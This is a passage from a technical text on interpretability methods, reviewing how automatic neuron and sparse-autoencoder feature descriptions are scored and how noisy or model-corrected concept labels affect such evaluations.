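Reading ten sentences for every neuron in a large model would take years. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave the task to GPT-4, covering all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations and wrote a short description of what they had in common.

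GPT-4 also helped to score the descriptions by using each one to predict the neuron's activation at every token of ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Most descriptions scored poorly, but more than 1,000 reached 0.8. In its summary of the work, OpenAI writes that this means that, according to GPT-4, they "account for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". OpenAI also warns that even these descriptions could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation.

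### Testing the descriptions on fresh sentences

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the best of these descriptions more strictly. They interpreted a description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. The description is wrong if the neuron is inactive on text that fits or active on text that doesn't, and each error needs its own test sentences.

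To test whether the neuron is active on everything that fits its description, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each into a sentence. To test whether everything that activates the neuron fits the description, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activate it and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fits. They checked the results by hand, found over 95% of the sentences valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

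Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons, chosen at random from about 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8. On average, only 64% of the words that fit a neuron's description activated the neuron, and only 50% of the words that activated the neuron fit its description. The researchers call the first figure precision and the second recall. Treating the neuron as the classifier, as in the bank example, swaps the names, so recall is 0.64 and precision is 0.50. The average F1 is 0.56 either way.

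These descriptions are much better than random ones, which gave an F1 of zero. But they cover only the best-scoring 0.6% of neurons. Among those neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 didn't indicate a better F1 (the correlation was −0.1), although a correlation is hard to detect when the scores only range from 0.8 to 1.

GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to days of the week, but it was also consistently active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it missed tended to be those without "on" before them. The neuron may respond partly to what follows "on", which in its strongest examples happened to be days. Another neuron's description was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "negligible" and "drastic", and the neuron responded to big changes about as strongly as to small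 ones. They also inspected 100 neurons that were active on words that didn't fit their descriptions. At least six were active on opposites of the described concept, such as "above" for a description about "below". In most of the other cases, the extra words were unrelated to the description but formed a coherent concept of their own.

The recall of 0.64 would not be quite the same on ordinary text, because GPT-3.5's lists give rare members of a concept as much weight as common ones. For a neuron described as responding to colours, "magenta" counts as much as "red", so a neuron that recognised only common colours would have higher recall on a sample of real sentences than on the list.

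### What the top of the ranking leaves out

A description can score this well and still be half wrong. Suppose the bank neuron is active on 1,000 sentences in a collection of 100,000.

| Sentences, by activation | Number | About a financial bank | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten strongest | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Next 90 | 90 | 72 | 0.80 |
| Next 400 | 400 | 160 | 0.40 |
| Weakest 500 | 500 | 58 | 0.12 |
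| All active sentences | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 |

A researcher who reads the ten sentences that activate the neuron most strongly will describe it as responding to financial banks. That description has a precision of 1.00 on those ten sentences, but 0.30 over the neuron's whole active range.

She can learn even less about recall from the ten sentences. If the collection has another 900 sentences about financial banks that don't activate the neuron, recall is 300/1,200, or 0.25, and if it has none, recall is 1.00, but the top ten are the same either way.

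Adding five random sentences, as in GPT-4's scoring, hardly helps. The description is wrong about 1,600 of the 100,000 sentences: the 700 that activate the neuron but aren't about financial banks, and the 900 that are about financial banks but don't activate it. The probability that five random sentences include none of these is 0.984⁵, or about 92%. Huang and colleagues make the same point with a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "2000 and 2001". If a share n of all excerpts contains "2001", five random excerpts would reveal the mistake with probability 1 − (1 − n)⁵, or about one time in 200 when n = 0.1%.

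EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source tools for describing neurons automatically, also warns that randomly chosen counterexamples are a weak test. Researchers have to look for stronger counterexamples deliberately, as Huang and colleagues did with their sentence pairs.

### Swapping activations between two prompts

Huang and colleagues also tested the use claim. Suppose that GPT-4's description of a neuron is "years". The test has three steps:

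1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check the next word. If the model relies on the neuron to represent the year, it should now write 2001 instead of 2024.

They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in this way, so they grouped neurons whose descriptions shared a subject, such as numbers, verbs or places. The groups covered about 80,000 descriptions. For each subject they devised two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital, and used prompts that GPT-2 XL already answered correctly. They then swapped larger and larger groups of neurons, starting with those whose descriptions scored best.

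For most tasks, these groups had about as much effect as the same number of random neurons, though neurons described as responding to numbers did better. A third selection, the neurons most active on words for the concept and least active on other words in the test prompts, did much better than both. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

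That third selection used a small concept dataset to search for neurons, so searching with labelled examples found influential neurons where using descriptions of the strongest examples did not. The comparison somewhat favours the search, because the researchers tested those neurons on the same prompts they used to choose them. The groups based on descriptions were also loose. Huang and colleagues point out that one neuron described as responding to "numerical values" might detect a number while another compares two numbers. The failure of single swaps also doesn't prove that any particular neuron is unused, because if many neurons carry the year, changing one may have no effect even though the model uses them all.

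### A narrower claim and a wider choice of examples

Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, however weak. A defender of Bills and colleagues could object that their claim was only about strong activations. A higher cut-off might well raise the precision of 0.50, but it couldn't raise the recall of 0.64, because a word that doesn't activate the neuron above zero won't activate it above a higher cut-off.

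The narrower claim is reasonable but less useful. Someone using such a neuron to monitor a model could treat a strong activation as good evidence that the concept was present, but could conclude very little from a weak activation or none. Weaker activations can also matter to the network's output, as they did in ResNet-50.

Another response is to give the describing model better examples. Most recent work of this kind describes the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, with only a few active at once. Each feature corresponds to a combination of neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) finds these features much easier to interpret than neurons. But researchers still describe them from the text that activates them, so the choice of examples matters just as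 much.

That paper also compared ways of choosing examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the comparison as showing that descriptions based only on the strongest examples are concise and specific but miss the rest of a feature's range, while descriptions based on examples sampled evenly from weak to strong can be too broad. *DECODE* (2026) samples evenly, with five examples from each of four bands of activation strength. For the bank neuron in the table, examples from the lower bands would at least show that most active sentences are about something else.

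A single sentence may also be too short to describe a neuron that responds to several unrelated patterns. *SAGE* (2025) has a language model propose several descriptions of a feature, test them on the feature and revise them. Bills and colleagues had already found that scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on how the neuron responded to them.

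These methods can correct the bias towards strong activations, but sampling more widely can't supply examples that the collection lacks. *FADE* (2025) traces gaps in some descriptions to a dataset that left out certain concepts, such as the start of a new line. A method that writes its own test sentences can cover concepts missing from the collection, but only those that the model generates.

### Redrawing and replacing the examples

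Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much these descriptions depend on the examples. They studied sparse autoencoder features in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, so their figures don't apply directly to neurons. Google's Gemini Flash described each feature from up to ten of the text sequences that activated it most. The researchers repeated this with text from the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia and computer code in turn. Separately, using only the Pile, they drew five new sets of ten examples from each feature's 100 strongest. For comparison, they also reworded each description without changing its meaning.

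They evaluated every description with four scores. Simulation is the score that Bills and colleagues used. For detection, a language model uses the description to tell activating sequences from random ones. For fuzzing, it judges whether the marked words in a sequence fit the description. Purity is an average precision, with a language model deciding which sequences fit the description.

To measure how consistent a score is, they used the intraclass correlation:

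ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within a feature)

The ICC would be 1 if each feature kept the same score every time, and close to 0 if the differences between features were only noise. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Values under 0.5 usually count as poor. In each cell of the table, the first number is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

| Score | Corpus replaced | Examples redrawn | Description reworded |
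|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.03, 0.16 | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.86, 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.82, 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.35, 0.16 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Purity | 0.12, 0.11 | −0.01, −0.08 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Except for fuzzing, the scores barely depend on a description's wording, but they depend heavily on the examples. A feature's simulation score on one draw of ten examples barely predicted its score on another draw from the same hundred.

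Pythia's mean detection score hides this because it stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora, even though the features with the best scores changed. When features were ranked by simulation score, the overlap between the top ten from the Pile and the top ten from C4 was only 0.68 times what chance would produce. With about 190 features to choose from, two random groups of ten share one feature about half the time, so there was practically no agreement.

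Some change between corpora is legitimate, because a feature for programming syntax should look different in Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this but point out that the Pile and C4 are both general web text, and that redrawing examples doesn't change the corpus.

It is less clear how much the descriptions themselves changed. The descriptions of a feature were highly similar across all conditions by two automatic measures, even when the scores varied widely. Much of the instability may therefore come from the scoring, since each detection score depends on at most ten activating sequences and ten random ones. But the measures would probably also count descriptions of "small changes" and "big changes" as similar, so high similarity is weak evidence that the descriptions stayed the same. A fair baseline would be the similarity between descriptions of unrelated features.

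The corpus also determined which features the researchers could describe. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active in the Pile sample, 215 were active in the Wikipedia sample and 190 were active in all four samples. Only 143 had ten activating sequences in the Pile sample, so some descriptions came from fewer examples. Each sample had only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, and larger samples would probably give steadier results.

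For image neurons, Yan and colleagues suggest reporting a set of labels instead of one, adding the most frequent labels until the set accounts for at least 95 of 100 resampled datasets. Researchers could do the same with written descriptions if they could reliably tell when two descriptions mean the same thing. To test the transfer claim, though, they would have to write a description from one corpus and score it on the others. Van der Ben and colleagues wrote and scored new descriptions for each corpus, so their results show how much the scores vary, but not whether a description from the Pile still holds in Wikipedia.

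## Experiments that corrupt the labels on purpose

A measure can reveal bad labels only if its score falls when the labels get worse. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by deliberately corrupting labels that they mostly had good reason to trust. The score fell reliably for only five of the measures.

### Nineteen methods in one form

They began by writing 19 published evaluation methods in a common form. Each method compares two lists of numbers, with one entry per input. The first list contains the neuron's activations. The second records whether, or how strongly, each input contains the concept, according to a labelled dataset, human raters, a language model or the prompts given to an image generator. The score is a function of the two lists. Methods can differ in the function, the source of the second list, the size of an input (a whole sentence, a token or a pixel) and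 the collection of inputs.

Researchers often test a label by showing people the images that activate a neuron most and asking whether the label fits them. This amounts to measuring the share of active inputs that have the label. It ignores all other inputs, so a label that is far too broad can get a perfect score.

Because Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept label as the prediction, they call the raters' measure recall, not precision.

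### Removing labels and adding false ones

The missing-labels test removes each of a concept's positive labels with probability one half. This makes the concept too narrow, like describing a neuron for pets as a neuron for dogs. The extra-labels test makes the concept too broad by incorrectly labeling random other inputs as positive until there are about twice as many positives.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 inputs contain the concept, and a neuron is active on exactly those 20. With correct labels, every measure in the table below equals 1.

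| Measure | 10 labels missing | 20 false labels added |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Share of active inputs that have the label | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Share of labelled inputs that activate the neuron | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When half the labels are missing, 10 inputs activate the neuron and have the label (TP = 10), 10 activate the neuron but lack the label (FN = 10), and 980 do neither (TN = 980). F1 is 2 × 10 / (2 × 10 + 10), or 0.67. Accuracy, the share of all inputs on which the label and the neuron agree, is still 0.99 because of the 980 true negatives. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating inputs that have the label (10/20) and the share of non-activating inputs that lack it (980/980), or 0.75.

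The 20 false labels affect balanced accuracy much less. All 20 active inputs still have the label, and 960 of the 980 inactive inputs still lack it, so balanced accuracy is 0.99. Treating the neuron as the prediction would swap the two scores, giving about 0.99 for the missing labels and 0.75 for the false ones. F1 would be 0.67 for both kinds of error, whether the neuron or the label is treated as the prediction.

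The problem gets worse as the concept gets rarer. If a share γ of the inputs contains the concept, removing half the concept's labels lowers accuracy by γ/2, and doubling them lowers balanced accuracy by γ/(2(1 − γ)). For a concept in one input out of 1,000, which is how often each class appears in ImageNet, both drops are about 0.0005. F1 falls by a third in both tests, however rare the concept is.

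### How the measures did on real neurons

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests in eight settings. Six used image models: the output neurons of two classifiers, hidden neurons in two classifiers, and two sets of detectors for 112 bird attributes. The other two used the outputs of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL for the 500 most common tokens in a sample of web text. Training assigns each output neuron a class or a token, so researchers know what it is meant to detect. For the hidden neurons, Oikarinen and colleagues treated the concept with the highest IoU as correct.

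They counted how often a neuron's score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A measure passed if its scores fell by that much for over 90% of neurons in both tests. It had to meet this threshold on average across the eight settings and also on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The percentages below are the averages for the eight settings.

| Measure | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Result |
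|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| AP, ranking inputs by the label | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| AP, ranking inputs by the neuron | 99.2% | 95.6% | borderline |
| Share of active inputs that have the label | 98.7% | 0.0% | fail |
| Share of labelled inputs that activate the neuron | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
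| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |
| AUC, ranking inputs by the label | 95.0% | 59.2% | fail |
| AUC, ranking inputs by the neuron | 52.8% | 100.0% | fail |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | fail |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | fail |

The last row is the kind of score that Bills and colleagues used for GPT-4's descriptions of neurons. Correlation passes on a full set of inputs but fails on a sample of the 25 strongest examples and 25 random ones, because 25 random inputs seldom include any of a rare concept's false labels.

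The average precision (AP) that Suau and colleagues use for expert units is the borderline case, because it failed one test on simulated neurons, but only when nearly half of the inputs contained the concept. Doubling the number of positive labels then marks almost every input as positive, so any ranking gets a near-perfect AP. This failure is a quirk of the test and is little evidence of how AP handles ordinary labelling errors in a balanced dataset.

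Averages also hide a bad result for F1 and IoU. Among the output neurons of a scene classifier trained on Places365, both measures fell for only 56.8% of neurons when labels were missing. The likely reason is that the chosen cut-off left each neuron active on far fewer images than its class contains. Network Dissection's fixed cut-off would have the same effect. Suppose sky covers a third of the picture area and a neuron's mask covers 0.5%, all of it sky. The IoU is 0.0150, and it falls only to 0.0148 if a random half of the sky labels are missing. A measure can therefore pass the test on average but barely respond to missing labels when the concept is common and the cut-off is strict.

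Real mistakes about concepts are seldom random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on ImageNet with categories from WordNet. They replaced a class with the next broader category, or a broad category with its largest subclass. Correlation, F1, IoU and both kinds of AP still fell for more than 90% of neurons in each test. These results are better evidence than those of the random tests that the measures can detect a label that is too broad or too narrow.

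### Picking the right concept from a list

A measure that falls when labels get worse may still score a wrong concept above the correct one. In ten settings, Oikarinen and colleagues used each measure to score every neuron-concept pair, then checked how well the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect result is 1. Correlation averaged 0.877, cosine similarity 0.867, AP with the label as the ranking 0.841, F1 and IoU both 0.814, and AP with the neuron as the ranking 0.690.

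The gap between correlation and neuron-ranked AP was widest for an ImageNet classifier when broad categories such as groups of animals were included, with correlation scoring 0.940 and AP 0.113. This is probably because AP depends only on the order of the inputs, while correlation also takes the size of the activation into account. For example, the classifier's beagle output may be very slightly higher for other dogs than for cars. Ranking pictures by that output would put the dogs above the cars and produce a high AP for "dog", even if the output is almost zero for most dogs.

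An expert unit could have the same fault. A neuron that responds strongly to sentences about trains and faintly to other vehicles could have an excellent AP for "vehicle". But the classifier's outputs are unusual, because training pushed each one towards a single class. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden neurons may behave differently, and nobody knows the correct concept for most hidden neurons.

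They recommend using measures that passed both tests, but have some reservations about cosine similarity. Adding 1 to every activation changes nothing important about a neuron, since the next layer can subtract it, but it reduced cosine similarity's result on one set of bird detectors almost to zero. Some measures that fail alone pass when combined. F1, which combines recall and precision, passes, and so does the harmonic mean of the two versions of balanced accuracy.

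Such combinations could reduce the cost of labelling. Raters can cheaply check whether a neuron's strongest examples show the concept, and an image generator can supply new examples of the concept to test whether they activate the neuron. Each check can catch errors that the other misses. A follow-up paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), instead asks raters about inputs from across the whole range of activations. Because raters make mistakes, it combines several ratings of each input using a statistical model of their errors. This model reduced the number of ratings needed for a given accuracy about fivefold.

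Measures that failed are still in use. *LINE* (2026), a paper on describing neurons in image models, lists AUC, average activation and average rank among the measures that existing methods try to maximise. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports average activation and AUC on generated images, although it also reports a correlation. There is a case for AUC here, because generated positives almost inevitably leave missing labels among the negatives, and these barely change the score. But the same insensitivity means that AUC can't rule out a description that is too narrow.

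### A good measure on a bad dataset

Passing the tests shows that a measure responds to errors added to a dataset, not that the dataset was right to begin with. Oikarinen and colleagues call passing necessary but not sufficient, and their algebra illustrates why. Removing a random half of the labels lowers F1 and IoU on average for any neuron that is active on at least one labelled input, even if the original labels were nonsense.

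A labelling rule might wrongly mark the coins on a river bank as financial, which raises the F1 of a neuron for money words. Deleting half of the labels will lower this F1, just as it would on a perfect dataset, so the test doesn't reveal the error. To find it, a researcher has to read the sentence or compare its label with an independent one.

The tests also start from a known concept and corrupt its labels at random. These errors resemble the ones that limit a perfect detector's AP for a homograph. Adding false labels to inputs with a particular keyword or topic would be closer to what happened in OneSeC. A neuron for that keyword should then score higher under any useful measure, because it would match the new labels better.

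### Training on flipped labels

Label errors can also affect results before anyone calculates a score, because researchers use labels to choose which parts of a model to examine. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that split a layer's activations into a longer list of features. If each feature corresponds to a single concept, as the developers of sparse autoencoders hope, a classifier that uses only a few features should be less likely to learn errors and accidental patterns in the training data.

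The researchers collected 113 classification datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, fake news, ungrammatical sentences, basketball players and texts that contain the phrase "living room". They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, and recorded one layer's activations at the last token.

To build a classifier from the features, they kept the 16 or 128 whose average activation differed most between positives and negatives, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this mainly with a plain probe, which is a logistic regression on the layer's original activations, but also with four other standard methods. They scored every method by AUC. The weakness of AUC for rare concepts matters less here, because most of the experiments used balanced classes.

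| Condition | What the researchers changed | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | between 2 and 1,024 training examples | unchanged |
| Unequal classes | positives from 5% to 95% of examples | same share of positives |
| Flipped labels | 0% to 50% of training labels reversed at random | original labels |
| Shifted data | nothing in training | different language, names or style |

For scarce data and unequal classes, they tested whether adding the features helps a researcher who already has the standard methods. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data, once with the features among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on the test data. This keeps the features from looking good merely because someone picked the best of many attempts after seeing the test results. With plenty of balanced data, they ended up choosing the features for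 14 of the 113 datasets, and including them as an option made the average result slightly worse.

When labels are flipped, the validation labels are wrong too and can't be trusted to pick the best method, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one feature classifier directly with the plain probe. The features showed no meaningful average advantage at any level of label noise, and they did worse as the noise increased. They also didn't help with scarce data or unequal classes. All three results held for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as well.

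The method of choosing features suggests one reason. Suppose a feature's average activation is μ₁ on true positives and μ₀ on true negatives, and a random share e of the labels on each side is wrong. The labelled positives then have an average of (1 − e)μ₁ + eμ₀, and the labelled negatives have (1 − e)μ₀ + eμ₁. The difference between them is

(1 − 2e)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Flipping 20% of the labels at random shrinks the difference in a relevant feature's average activation between the two classes to 60% of its original size, and flipping 50% removes it. Differences that arise by chance don't shrink, and an autoencoder with 16,000 features will have many of them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) likewise warns that in a search through thousands of features, many will appear to follow any label by chance. Adding examples reduces these chance differences, but if the labeling errors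 consistently follow a cue, a feature that detects the cue will still show a real difference.

### An English "living room"

Kantamneni and colleagues tested the transfer claim more directly with shifted data. For eight of the datasets, they trained classifiers on the usual texts and tested them on 300 shifted ones. They translated three datasets into another language, and in three more they altered names or substituted cartoon characters for historical figures. For the other two, they used existing collections of harder examples. The feature classifiers often lost more accuracy than the plain probe.

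One feature seemed to detect living rooms in English texts, where it separated those with the phrase "living room" from the rest with an AUC of 0.99. Its automatic description also mentioned living rooms and parlours. On French texts, the AUC was 0.64. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and didn't respond to the French one. An English dataset would have supported the description even if it had been carefully labelled.

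The dataset's labels marked whether a particular English phrase was present, so a feature that detects the phrase fits those labels. That doesn't show that the feature represents the idea of a living room. Some components do respond across languages, such as the multilingual neurons that Riemenschneider and Frank studied, but a researcher has to include those languages in the dataset to find out which ones.

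Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the classifiers failed because they had picked up irrelevant features. They took the eight strongest features for a task, had a language model rank them by how relevant their descriptions seemed, and removed the less relevant ones. For the living-room task, keeping only the top feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024, far less than the shift had lowered it, so the main problem there was the relevant feature itself. The feature that did best on the French texts had a description about scientific experiments and laboratory equipment, and the language model had ranked it last. Either the description was wrong or the translated test set contained a cue of its own.

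### Faults that the features exposed

The features were more useful for examining the datasets than for classifying them. In one dataset, a single feature separated texts by people from texts by ChatGPT with an AUC of 0.82, but it was mostly active on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the last token of each text and found that the machine-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Their classifiers read only the last token's activations, so this cue was directly available to them. Without that check, a researcher could have reported that the feature encodes machine-written prose.

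Text length had a similar effect in other datasets. One feature, described as responding to mathematical or programming notation, had AUCs of 0.990, 0.988 and 0.991 for three categories of news story. A single feature ranks texts on a scale with only two ends, so it can't separate each of three topics from all the others. The positives and negatives must have differed in some other way, and Kantamneni and colleagues attribute the result to length. The same feature scored 1.000 on a dataset that labeled whether a text was short.

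This suggests an easy check for any concept dataset. If one component scores highly for several unrelated concepts, the datasets probably share a cue. The appendix of the 2020 expert-unit paper lists scores for 1,641 concepts, so one could run the check there by counting how often the same neuron scores highest for unrelated concepts.

The researchers also used features to find wrong labels in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They examined sentences labelled "grammatical" that strongly activated a feature for ungrammatical text, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." Three language models then judged 1,000 CoLA sentences, and their majority verdict differed from the original label for 25% of them. The equivalent figure for native speakers in an earlier check was 13%, so the models may have been stricter than people or misjudged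 some sentences.

On sentences where the models disagreed with the label, that single feature was right more often than a classifier with 128 features, which was well ahead of the plain probe. But across all sentences, the feature and both classifiers agreed with the models' verdicts about equally often, so the feature must have done worse than the probe where the original labels were right. The results therefore don't show that the feature represents grammar while the probe only learned CoLA's mistakes.

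Suppose 250 of 1,000 sentences are mislabelled. A classifier that reproduces every label gets 750 sentences right and the 250 mislabelled ones wrong. A classifier that gets 125 of the mislabelled sentences right can have the same total only if it gets 125 of the others wrong. If only the mislabelled sentences are counted, any classifier that departs from their labels scores higher than one that reproduces them, even if it departs at random. The comparison shows that disagreement with the labels can help find ones to check, but it doesn't show that the component that disagrees is more accurate.

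The plain probe could find the same faults. Logistic regression trained on CoLA also picked out sentences with wrong labels, including the one about tobacco. When the researchers ran the probe for machine-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other writing, it too was most active on punctuation. Features have a practical advantage because public databases already list descriptions and examples for many of them. They also separate a dataset's cues, which a single probe mixes together. But automatic descriptions need checking. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write theirs, and it described the punctuation feature as one for statistical data and measurements. It also described a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 as one for the names of researchers.

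### Whether the result depends on weak or strong competitors

Bricken and colleagues (2024) had reported a slight advantage for sparse autoencoder features on a dataset about biological weapons, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets. The features beat the standard methods on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2% when both used only the last token. When the plain probe could also weight different tokens, the features' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Most of the apparent advantage seems to have come from reading the whole text.

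Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also reported that features did better on safety-related datasets. They used all of an autoencoder's features and reduced each to on or off, but compared them only with probes that read one token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that reducing features to on or off made their results worse, but they did not repeat the whole procedure with every feature included, so the disagreement isn't fully resolved.

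If a quarter of CoLA's labels are questionable, a plain probe might outperform a sparse autoencoder partly by learning the errors. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) rules this out by using artificial activations whose true features are known exactly. Plain probes for the 4,096 most frequent features had an average F1 of 0.974, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88, so the gap can't be due only to label noise. The probes' AUC was 0.9999, which again shows that AUC is a poor measure of errors on uncommon features.

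A probe's success doesn't show that the autoencoder has learned meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions in which one part keeps its random starting values. When classifiers used the best five features, the partly random versions trailed by only 3% to 8%. Apparently, researchers can use a labelled dataset to pick a few useful features from thousands, even when training has had limited influence on them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a related control, a classifier built on 20 active features picked at random.

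*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds that linear probes and sparse autoencoders both fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. It attributes the failure to concepts sharing directions, which they have to do when a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A probe may then separate the combinations it was trained on, but there may be no single straight boundary that works for all the others.

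Errors on deliberately difficult examples can be hard to interpret. A probe trained on data where money words appear only with financial banks may misclassify a sentence about coins on a river bank. The probe may have learned to rely on money words, or the layer may represent both ideas in a way that a linear probe can't separate. Retraining the probe with such sentences included, then testing it on new ones, would help distinguish these explanations.

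## Concept labels written or corrected by language models

Suau and colleagues could not have checked 2.5 million automatically labelled sentences by hand. A language model can now label a word's meaning in a sentence for less than a cent. Researchers are using such models to correct old labels, write new examples and label text on the scale of a training corpus. The new labels can be better than the old ones, but it matters for a concept dataset whether the remaining errors are random or follow a cue that the model under study also uses.

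### Finding the doubtful labels

The most careful correction so far concerns word senses. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) started from a version of the standard English benchmark that another group had corrected in 2022. It contains 4,917 words in context, each with a WordNet sense as its label. Having experts review all of them would have cost too much, so the researchers ran eight variants of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, and flagged the 363 items where at least six of the eight disagreed with the label.

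Three professional lexicographers then reviewed the flagged items without seeing the existing labels or each other's answers. If at least two chose the same sense, it became the label.

| Result of the review | Items | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All three chose the same sense | 124 | kept |
| Two of the three chose the same sense | 183 | kept |
| At least two found the item unanswerable | 27 | removed |
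| No two chose the same sense | 29 | removed |

Of the 307 items the reviewers kept, 211 received a new label. The corrected benchmark, lexEN, has 4,861 items. To make long lists of senses easier to read, the software highlighted those that an earlier annotation or an automated system had marked as plausible. The highlighting may have influenced the reviewers' choices, but nobody measured whether it did.

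Many of GPT-5.5's apparent mistakes were errors in the benchmark's labels. Its answers on the 4,861 items stayed the same, but its accuracy rose from 85.4% with the original labels to 91.8% with the 2022 corrections and 95.6% with lexEN. The accuracy of ConSeC, a specialised system from 2021, rose less across the same three sets of labels, from 81.8% to 84.2% and then 84.9%.

The final figure is probably slightly too high, because a label could only change if GPT-5.5 disputed it. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released after the selection, gained 3.3 points from the last correction, while GPT-5.5 gained 3.8. The corrections therefore don't favour GPT-5.5 alone, although they might favour readings that several language models share.

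On the 307 items that stayed in the benchmark, GPT-5.5 chose the same sense as the experts only 66.1% of the time. If it had relabelled those items by itself, about a third of its labels would have contradicted the experts'.

### Wrong labels and distinctions that experts can't reproduce

The three lexicographers gave the same answer on only 129 of the 363 items, or 35.5%. Philippov and colleagues measure their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

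κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The three pairs of reviewers agreed on 57.3%, 46.8% and 59.0% of the items, for an average observed agreement of 54.4%. Chance agreement is only about 1.5%, because every word has its own list of senses and two answers drawn from the whole review would rarely match. Kappa is therefore (0.544 − 0.015) ÷ (1 − 0.015), or 0.537, which is usually considered moderate. Calculating chance agreement from each word's own list of senses lowers kappa to 0.43.

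GPT-5.5 had flagged these items as doubtful, so experts would almost certainly agree more often on a random sample of words.

Some of the old labels were wrong. In a sentence about American companies winning stakes in "auctioned fields", the old label gave "fields" the sense of cleared land. All three reviewers chose the sense of a region with something valuable underground, such as oil. More careful labelling can fix this kind of mistake.

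Other disagreements can't be resolved this way. WordNet has separate senses of "say" for expressing something in words, uttering it aloud and stating it as an opinion. The reviewers split over a sentence that quotes a scientist without making clear whether he spoke or wrote. Asking more experts might produce a majority, but the sentence would still be ambiguous.

To estimate how much of the disagreement was of this second kind, Philippov and colleagues merged WordNet's senses into broader groups and rescored the same answers. Unanimous items rose from 129 to 229, and kappa rose by 0.203 to 0.740. Merging categories always makes agreement easier, so they also tried 1,000 random merges with groups of the same sizes. These raised kappa by 0.093 on average, and none raised it by as much as 0.203. The broader groups came from Glite, the dictionary company where most of the researchers work. With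 three public groupings, kappa reached only 0.575 to 0.683, so the size of the effect depends on the grouping.

The same distinction applies to the homograph concepts in the 2020 search for expert units. Suppose two experts disagree on a random 20% of the sentences for a homograph with equal numbers of positives and negatives. A neuron that matched the first expert exactly would have an AP of only 0.76 against the second expert's labels, by the calculation for a perfect detector with random label errors. A low score, such as the one for the two commercial senses of "market", may partly reflect sentences with no single correct label.

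### Relabelling a whole corpus

Philippov and colleagues also used two language models to relabel all of SemCor, the hand-labelled corpus that Scarlini and colleagues had compared with OneSeC. Relabelling its 226,036 sense labels cost $866 with GPT-5.5 and $155 with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. GPT-5.5's labels differed from the originals in 21.3% of cases and Gemma's in 21.9%. For both models, the labels differed most often for verbs, at around 30%.

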